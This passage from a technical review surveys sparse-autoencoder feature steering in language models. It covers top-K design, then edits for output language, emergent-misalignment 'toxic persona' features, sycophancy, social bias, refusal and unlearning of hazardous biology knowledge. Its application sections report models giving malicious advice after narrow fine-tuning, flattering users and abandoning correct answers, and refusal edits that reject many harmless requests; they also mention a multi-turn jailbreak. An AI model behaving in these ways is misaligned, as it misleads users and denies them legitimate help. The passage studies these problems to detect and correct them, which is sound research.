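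With K = 2, the separate features reconstruct every token exactly, but so do features along (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1). A purely French token, (1, 0), needs both tilted features, with values 1.04 and 0.21, so this pair would reconstruct it with some error if K were 1. Steering with the first tilted feature adds French and subtracts a little legal language. A K that is too large therefore puts less pressure on training to find directions that match single concepts.

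The evidence for these two mechanisms is mostly indirect. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that merging explains why two of their tests favoured a high L0, but didn't test this. Reconstruction error could also explain it. In targeted probe perturbation, the program adds the error back after the edit, so any part of the concept that the SAE missed survives. In RAVEL, the program leaves the error out, so more accurate features can transfer more of what distinguishes Tokyo from Paris. But both explanations also seem to apply to spurious correlation removal, which didn't favour a high L0, so neither is complete.

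SAEBench and Wang's group both found that, when K is large, a feature's description predicts its activity less well as more features become active. Jørgensen and Hansen's results give little support to the inference that these features also steer worse, at least over the range of sparsity they tested.

### A fixed number of features on every token

Another possible disadvantage of top-K is that it has to keep weak feature values on simple tokens, which BatchTopK can drop. These values don't directly affect an edit that adds the same direction to every token. They could affect a conditional edit, such as the one in SAEBench's unlearning test, which clamps a feature only where it is active, because a value of 0.2 would trigger the same strong clamp as a value of 20. They could also distort feature selection based on how often a feature is active. Setting a minimum value for counting a feature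 as active would deal with both problems. Neither SAEBench nor Wang's group tested the effect of these weak values separately, and BatchTopK's steadier gains could have other causes.

Ferrao and colleagues tested a fixed budget on the adapter's edits, not on the SAE's code. Using the earlier version of their 2B adapter, they kept only the largest edits on each token and tried budgets from 0.1% to 12.8% of all features, doubling each time. The best budget was 1.6%, or about 1,050 edits per token, with a preference loss of 2.69. The learned thresholds gave a lower loss, 2.60, with edits to only 0.55% of features.

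The learned thresholds needed far fewer edits, but top-K, which fixes the number of edits per token, still achieved about 98% of the reduction in loss. Ferrao's group argues that the adapter benefits from making more edits on complex inputs than on simple ones. They cite their finding that the adapter edits a few features very often and most features rarely. But this finding is about how often each feature is edited, and doesn't show that the number of edits varies from token to token. The thresholds also differ between features, which alone could explain their advantage.

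### When to use top-K

Top-K is a sound choice for strengthening a concept, as long as the user tests how each candidate feature changes the output. A K of about 50 to 150 is a reasonable starting point. *Qwen-Scope*'s SAEs use a K of 50 or 100, and avoiding top-K is not a good enough reason to train replacements.

BatchTopK is probably the best choice for training a new SAE, because it reconstructs activations a little better and can use fewer features on simple tokens. For removing a concept or changing one fact in isolation, the Matryoshka version is probably better. Plain top-K is least suitable for edits that apply wherever a feature is active, unless the user also sets a minimum activation value.

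## What the edits achieve in applications and what else they change

Making a model mention a topic is a convenient test of feature edits, but few people would use them for that purpose. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers tried feature edits on more practical tasks, such as choosing the output language, refusing harmful requests and correcting medical errors. The edits controlled language and persona fairly reliably, but corrected no errors in the medical study. Edits for refusal produced many more refusals but also greatly weakened unrelated abilities.

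### Language choice

Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, looked for features that represent a single language. Many of the features that are active on a Portuguese sentence respond to punctuation, spaces and other things found in any text. The method uses random tokens to filter these out:

1. Take 100 sentences in the target language, and generate a sequence of random tokens of similar length for each.
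2. Keep the features that are active in every sentence.
3. Discard those that are also active in every random sequence.

On Llama 3.1 8B, this usually leaves fewer than five features per language. The steering vector is the sum of these features' decoder directions, each weighted by the feature's average value on the sentences. Skipping step 3 made the model about 18 times less likely to answer in the right language.

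Wong and colleagues also removed the directions of a language's two strongest features from the activations, one layer at a time. The model then predicted text in that language much worse, while its predictions for other languages hardly changed. Removing the English features, however, had almost no effect. They suggest that English is mixed up with general concepts in models trained mostly on English.

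The table gives average scores for Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The translation score is the share of outputs in the right language multiplied by BLEU, which measures how closely their wording matches a reference translation. In the second task, the model reads an English passage and answers a question in another language. The score measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| | Translation | Answers in another language |
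|---|---|---|
| No steering, language not named | 1.6 | 13.2 |
| Language named in the prompt | 30.8 | 10.8 |
| Difference-in-means | 20.5 | 18.9 |
| LangFIR | 21.8 | 19.4 |

LangFIR's lead over difference-in-means is small, and on the second task with Gemma 3 4B it scored lower, 20.0 against 21.7. Its main advantage is that it needs only sentences in the target language, while difference-in-means used sentences paired with their translations. Naming the language in the prompt worked best for translation but failed on the second task, where the models mostly answered in English. The instruction came before a long English passage, so repeating it afterwards might have helped.

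### Misaligned personas

A model fine-tuned on bad advice about one subject can start giving malicious answers about others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. GPT-4o, for example, suggested robbing a bank as a quick way to make money after training on incorrect advice about car maintenance. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an SAE with 2.1 million features to find out why. (This Wang group works at OpenAI and is separate from the two mentioned earlier.)

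They compared each feature's average value on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and took the 1,000 features that had increased most. They then steered with each of these and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best, setting each feature's strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. The most effective represents what they call a "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models.

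The features worked across models trained on different kinds of bad advice, so they aren't specific to one dataset. But Wang and colleagues used the same 44 questions to select the features and to measure their effect, so the measured control is probably somewhat better than it would be on new questions.

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features whose activity had fallen most. The one that fell furthest is most active on the marker that opens each assistant reply. Adding its direction, at 0.4 times the typical length of the activation, brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in all the misaligned models. The other features that restored good behaviour all made incoherent answers more common.

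Subtracting many of these features from the original model did little to make it malicious. OpenAI therefore distinguishes the persona features that cause misalignment from the assistant features that protect against it.

These are some of the best results for feature editing, but coherent text is weak evidence that an edit did no damage. A model can write fluently and still lose much of its knowledge, as the refusal experiments below show. Further fine-tuning is also a simple alternative. Wang and colleagues completely removed the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on about 200 harmless examples. A developer who can fine-tune this way may find the features more useful as a warning than for editing, since the toxic persona feature sometimes rose before the model gave any misaligned answers to the test questions.

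### Sycophancy

Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them too much. They suspected that it depends on whether the model treats its output as addressed to somebody. To find the relevant features, they gave a model the same texts with either conversational instructions or instructions to continue the text, and compared the feature values in its responses. One feature rose most in conversation and another in plain continuation.

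The researchers then added each feature's direction at every token. In the first test, a user challenges a correct answer with "Are you sure?", and the score is the percentage of these answers the model abandons. The second test measures how far the model validates users who describe a personal conflict. Lower scores are better on both.

| | Gemma-2-9B-IT, answers abandoned | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answers abandoned | Gemma-2-9B-IT, validation | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, validation |
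|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 75.5 | 72.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Conversation feature added | 85.1 | 75.4 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Continuation feature added | 73.5 | 67.0 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The scores moved in the expected direction in both models, but the edits reduced abandoned answers only slightly. Even with the better edit, Llama abandoned two thirds of its correct answers.

In Sun and colleagues' experiments, adding the continuation feature to the base Llama model cut abandoned answers from 47.8% to 29.4%, a bigger drop than in either conversational model. This result doesn't fit their conclusion that these directions affect sycophancy only in models trained for conversation.

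The researchers also removed these and related directions from the models' weights, which in most cases made the models worse at working out who was being addressed in a group conversation. Using the directions to reduce flattery might therefore also weaken this useful ability.

### Social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether steering features in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model behind Golden Gate Claude, could reduce social bias. The researchers chose 29 features related to bias and political views and steered each at strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU and on a test of medical research questions held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. If these strengths are multiples of each feature's maximum activation, as in earlier work on the same model, Golden Gate Claude's setting of 10 was well outside the −5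 to 5 range.

Within the range, some features worked as their labels suggest. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Other effects were harder to predict:

- A feature labelled "gender bias awareness" increased the score for gender bias by 10% over the same range. It also increased the score for age bias by 13%, although it isn't particularly active on text about age.
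- The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration itself changed them by only 3.9%.

A feature that is active in discussions of gender bias might increase the model's focus on gender, which could explain why it raised the bias score. The immigration result is a clearer warning against relying on feature labels, because the feature with the obvious label had less than a fifth of the effect of a feature for a different political issue.

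Two features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, looked useful because they reduced bias on all nine dimensions of BBQ, the bias test mentioned earlier. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature reduced the overall bias score by about 3% and the age-bias score by 17%, without lowering accuracy on the test. The neutrality feature lowered accuracy slightly.

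These results come from multiple-choice questions, with only ten sampled answers per question. In a preliminary comparison, Anthropic found that prompts were about as effective and specific as feature edits on the political questions. The study therefore doesn't show that someone who wants less biased answers should edit features instead of changing the prompt.

### Refusal

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* measured side effects more thoroughly than most studies. The researchers trained a top-K SAE with K = 32 and 24,576 features on layer 6 of Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. They asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail and found fewer than 100 features active in its refusal. They then clamped these features one at a time on a sample of harmful requests and identified the one that increased refusals most consistently.

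The table shows the effect, in percentages, of clamping it to 10 or 12. Wild Guard is a set of harmful and harmless requests, some disguised to mislead the model. The multi-turn attack builds up to a harmful request gradually over a conversation.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Multi-turn attack success | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.3 | 6.0 | 55.9 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
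| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 29.4 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Clamped to 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 42.7 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Clamped to 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 32.6 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

Without an edit, the model refused harmful requests 52 percentage points more often than harmless ones. The gap was 50 points at a clamp of 10 and 28 points at a clamp of 12. The edit made the model refuse more of everything and didn't make it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. (The prompt has its own weakness. On another set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, it caused more refusals than either clamp.)

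The researchers found no refusals in the answers to the general tests, so refusals can't explain the lower scores. The SAE's reconstruction error can't explain them either, because the program added it back. On MMLU, the steered model chose option C far more often than the others.

To test whether refusal is unusually risky to edit, the researchers clamped a feature that makes the model discuss philosophy. In some tests, accuracy fell at least as much as it had with the refusal edit, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from strong edits in general.

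A smaller experiment with Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, while scores fell from 68.0% to 59.1% on MMLU and from 78.9% to 60.7% on GSM8K.

These 2024 results apply to one clamped feature in each model, and later methods had smaller side effects. SAILS, which trains a LoRA from SAE directions instead of clamping a feature, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ability score by only 0.004, although its tests were different from those used in 2024.

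### Hazardous knowledge

Removing knowledge is harder than strengthening a behaviour, because the model must lose one subject and keep the rest. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) tested removal on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. Farrell, Lau and Conmy used only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, to be fairly sure it knew the answers.

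In one test, they edited a feature for evolution and natural selection in Gemma-2B. Its highest value on the biology questions was 10.88. The researchers set the feature to a chosen value wherever it was active, and watched the model's answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats:

| Feature set to | Effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | The correct answer keeps a probability above 99% |
| −5 | Very little change |
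| −10 to −15 | The correct answer becomes less likely |
| −18 to −20 | A wrong answer has a probability above 99% |

Setting the feature to zero had no effect, so the knowledge must have been available elsewhere in the activation, such as in other features or the reconstruction error. Setting it to −20 removed the feature's contribution and also pushed the activation in the opposite direction by about twice the feature's highest value. The model then confidently gave a wrong answer, as if it had learned something false.

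For the main comparison, Farrell and colleagues chose features that were often active on biology texts but active on less than 1% of ordinary Wikipedia tokens. They edited 10, 20 or 50 of these at once in Gemma-2-2B and compared the results with RMU, which fine-tunes the model to disrupt its activations on hazardous text and preserve them elsewhere. Both methods could remove similar amounts of knowledge. The SAE edits did more damage than RMU on unrelated questions about subjects such as history and geography, but less to the model's predictions on general web text, perhaps because the edited features are inactive on most of it.

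To test whether the biology directions mattered, the researchers used the same features to detect biology but pushed the activation along random directions. In Gemma-2-2B, this removed much less knowledge and did more damage. In the older Gemma-2B, random directions worked just as well. The SAE in that model was acting as a biology detector, and almost any large disturbance on the tokens it detected was enough to make the model fail.

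The knowledge also remains in the weights, so anyone who can run the model without the edit can recover it. RMU has a similar weakness: earlier work removed a single direction from the activations and recovered much of the knowledge RMU had suppressed. SAEBench later made this kind of negative clamping a standard test, which helps compare SAEs but doesn't solve either problem.

### Correcting clinical errors

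The most negative result comes from *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, March 2026), which tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient cases, of which 144 needed urgent attention. The model recognised 65 of the urgent cases. Yet a linear probe trained on its activations separated urgent from harmless cases with a score of 0.982, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

The researchers trained an SAE on the activations and found 3,695 features associated with urgent cases. They clamped the top 20 to the average values those features had in cases the model had recognised, and then to twice those values. Neither edit corrected any of the 79 errors or changed any of the 65 correct answers. A dense steering vector at high strength corrected 19 errors but made 4 correct answers wrong.

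Basu and colleagues conclude that the model encodes nearly perfect knowledge but fails to use it. The probe's score makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is, for two reasons.

The first is the data. One physician wrote half of the cases, and the other half were real messages from patients. The physician's half contained 132 of the 144 urgent cases, and the patients' half contained 188 of the 256 harmless ones. A probe that detected only which half a case came from would score about 0.83. The actual probe scored higher, but part of its success could come from the style of the text.

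The study also counted errors by searching each answer for particular keywords, which often missed advice phrased as an instruction to a third person, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised the model's measured detection rate from 45% to 73%, so about half of the supposed errors may not have been errors.

The SAE was also poor. The researchers trained its 16,384 features on 62,662 activations, fewer than four per feature. An average of 1,455 features were active on each token, compared with 50 to 150 in most SAEs used for steering. Clamping random features had no effect either. Passing an activation through an imperfect SAE would normally change at least some of a model's wording, so seeing no change at all could mean that the edit was too weak or that the program didn't insert it properly. The study shows that this SAE didn't help, a much narrower finding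 than its title suggests.

### How reliably the target moved, and how much moved with it

The table puts the applications in rough order, starting with those where the edit worked best and had the fewest known side effects.

| Application | Effect on the target | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Consistent across three models and twelve languages | Hardly any effect on predicting text in other languages |
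| Misaligned personas | Strong in several fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o | Almost no incoherent text with the best feature, more with the others |
| Sycophancy | In the right direction in two models, but often small | Some loss in recognising who is being addressed |
| Social bias | Reduced on nine dimensions by two features out of 29 | Unpredictable changes in other biases and political answers |
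| Refusal | Strong | Many refusals of harmless requests, and large losses in knowledge and mathematics |
| Hazardous knowledge | Partial, and only with strongly negative values | More damage to unrelated questions than with fine-tuning |
| Clinical errors | None | None |

The order is only approximate, because the studies didn't check for the same side effects, and testing fewer abilities tends to reveal fewer losses. For instance, the language experiments measured predictions and translation quality, while the refusal experiments also tested mathematics.

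Still, the successful edits produce something wanted in every output, such as German text or a helpful persona, so adding a constant direction works. But a model should refuse only some requests and flag only some patients, so a constant push towards refusal or alarm will be wrong in other cases. FSRL's adapter could vary its edits with the input, but the model still lost most of its mathematical ability, so being able to vary the edits isn't enough by itself.

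The researchers who studied refusal suggest editing only when a separate classifier flags a request as possibly harmful. This would leave answers to most harmless requests unchanged, though the edited answers could still contain more mistakes. The approach also depends on a reliable trigger. The biology edits already applied only where the chosen features were active, and they still damaged answers about unrelated subjects.

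### Why the effects spread

A feature edit changes one entry in the sparse code, but later layers read the whole activation. Let $\phi_j(x)$ be the value of some feature $j$ at a later layer, as a function of the activation $x$ at the edited layer. If the edit adds $\alpha$ times the decoder direction $w_i$, then for a small edit

$$\phi_j(x + \alpha w_i) - \phi_j(x) \approx \alpha\, \nabla \phi_j(x) \cdot w_i$$

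The gradient $\nabla \phi_j(x)$ is the direction in which the later feature is most sensitive to change. The edit doesn't change that feature only if the edit's direction is at right angles to this gradient. Because there are far more features than dimensions, not all such pairs of directions can be at right angles.

Even unrelated directions overlap a little. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's largest regular strength for that model was 400, so such an edit moves the activation by about 8 units along a typical unrelated direction and by 120 along a related one with a similarity of 0.3. A later feature's threshold may prevent a shift of 8 from activating the feature, but probably not a shift of 120.

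**One feature can also serve several purposes.** When Sun's group searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for features that recognise a chat format and for features that recognise a user speaking in the first person, the same feature ranked first in both searches. Strengthening it for one purpose would affect the other. The anti-abortion feature in Claude may be similar, since views on abortion and immigration often occur together in political writing and a model could use one direction to help predict both. In such cases, reducing the overlap between decoder directions wouldn't help, because the side effect comes from the feature's own direction.

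The formula for small edits stops working as the strength increases. In Phi-3 Mini, clamping the refusal feature to 10 lowered MMLU by 10 points. Clamping it to 12 lowered MMLU by 33 points, far more than the 12 or so expected if the damage were proportional to the clamp. At some strength, the edited activation presumably becomes unlike anything the later layers received in training, which makes their response hard to predict. Anthropic saw a similar sharp drop outside its safe range.

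Part of this effect comes from the rescaling described earlier, which shrinks the original content when an edit adds a long vector. When the added vector is at right angles to the activation and 0.4 times as long, the strength that worked for the assistant persona, the original content keeps 93% of its usual size. When the vector is as long as the activation, the original content keeps 71%. Information about arithmetic, grammar and the user's question all shrinks by the same proportion, whatever feature the edit uses.

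Small edits have the opposite problem, because they may not change the model's output. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for their clamps, but they didn't test this. A simpler possible explanation is that the same information is also present in other features, or in parts of the activation that the SAE doesn't capture, so it survives when only a few features are changed. Comparing the edited and unedited activations at each layer would help to separate the two explanations. The difference should shrink from one layer to the next if later layers compensate, but it can persist without affecting the answer if the information is redundant.

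Either way, the user has to strengthen the edit to get a result, which makes the other problems worse. For example, removing the biology feature's contribution did nothing, and the edit worked only when it pushed the activation well below zero.

### Predicting side effects before an edit

Testing every candidate feature at several strengths is slow, so a cheap way to reject the worst ones would be useful. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict how cleanly a feature would steer from measurements that don't require steering. These included:

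- how similar its decoder direction is to those of its nearest neighbours
- how often it is active, and how many other features tend to be active with it
- how strongly its direction changes the token scores when the remaining layers are skipped

The study measured stability and collateral for 300 features in each of four models. Stability is the average absolute cosine similarity between the edit's effect on token scores in each context and its average effect across contexts. A feature that always changes the scores in the same way has a stability of 1. Collateral is the number of later-layer features that the edit changes by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the edit's effect on token scores.

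Duan fitted a linear model to most of the features and tested its predictions on the rest. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and measured values. For this test, the stability measure also includes whether the effect reverses between contexts. The last column uses the number of later features that change, not divided by the size of the effect.

| Model | Stability | Later features changed |
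|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 |

These predictions are useful but far from precise. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a correlation of 0.63 means the method orders about 72% of feature pairs correctly, and a correlation of 0.38 means about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In a more practical test of whether the predictions help someone choose features, Duan steered on new text with features that the method expected to be clean or messy. In GPT-2 small, the "clean" features were more stable (0.61 against 0.54) and had 13% less collateral. In Pythia-70M only their stability was better, and in Llama only their collateral was lower, by 26%. In Gemma-2-2B they had just 4% less collateral and were no more stable.

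No single measurement reliably predicted side effects in every model. In GPT-2 small, features in crowded parts of the decoder had more side effects, while in Pythia-70M and Llama the best predictor was a feature's direct effect on token scores. Someone with a new model would therefore have to measure the side effects of a few hundred features to fit a predictor before using it to screen the rest. Switching to a Llama SAE with four times as many features also made the screening less reliable.

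Even the "clean" features were not very stable in the larger models. Their average stability was 0.17 in Gemma and 0.22 in Llama, so the same edit affected the token scores quite differently in different contexts.

The edits were also much smaller than those people use for steering. The main experiments added each decoder direction at a strength of 1, on the last token only. In Gemma-2-2B, where activations can have lengths in the hundreds, an edit of that size hardly changes the activation. The predictions may therefore be informative about overlapping directions, but they don't cover the damage that starts when an edit pushes the model outside its normal range. In GPT-2 small, doubling the strength to 2 already weakened the advantage in collateral. The method could still help a user shorten a list of candidate features, but the user would need to test the remaining ones at full strength,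 on abilities unrelated to the target.
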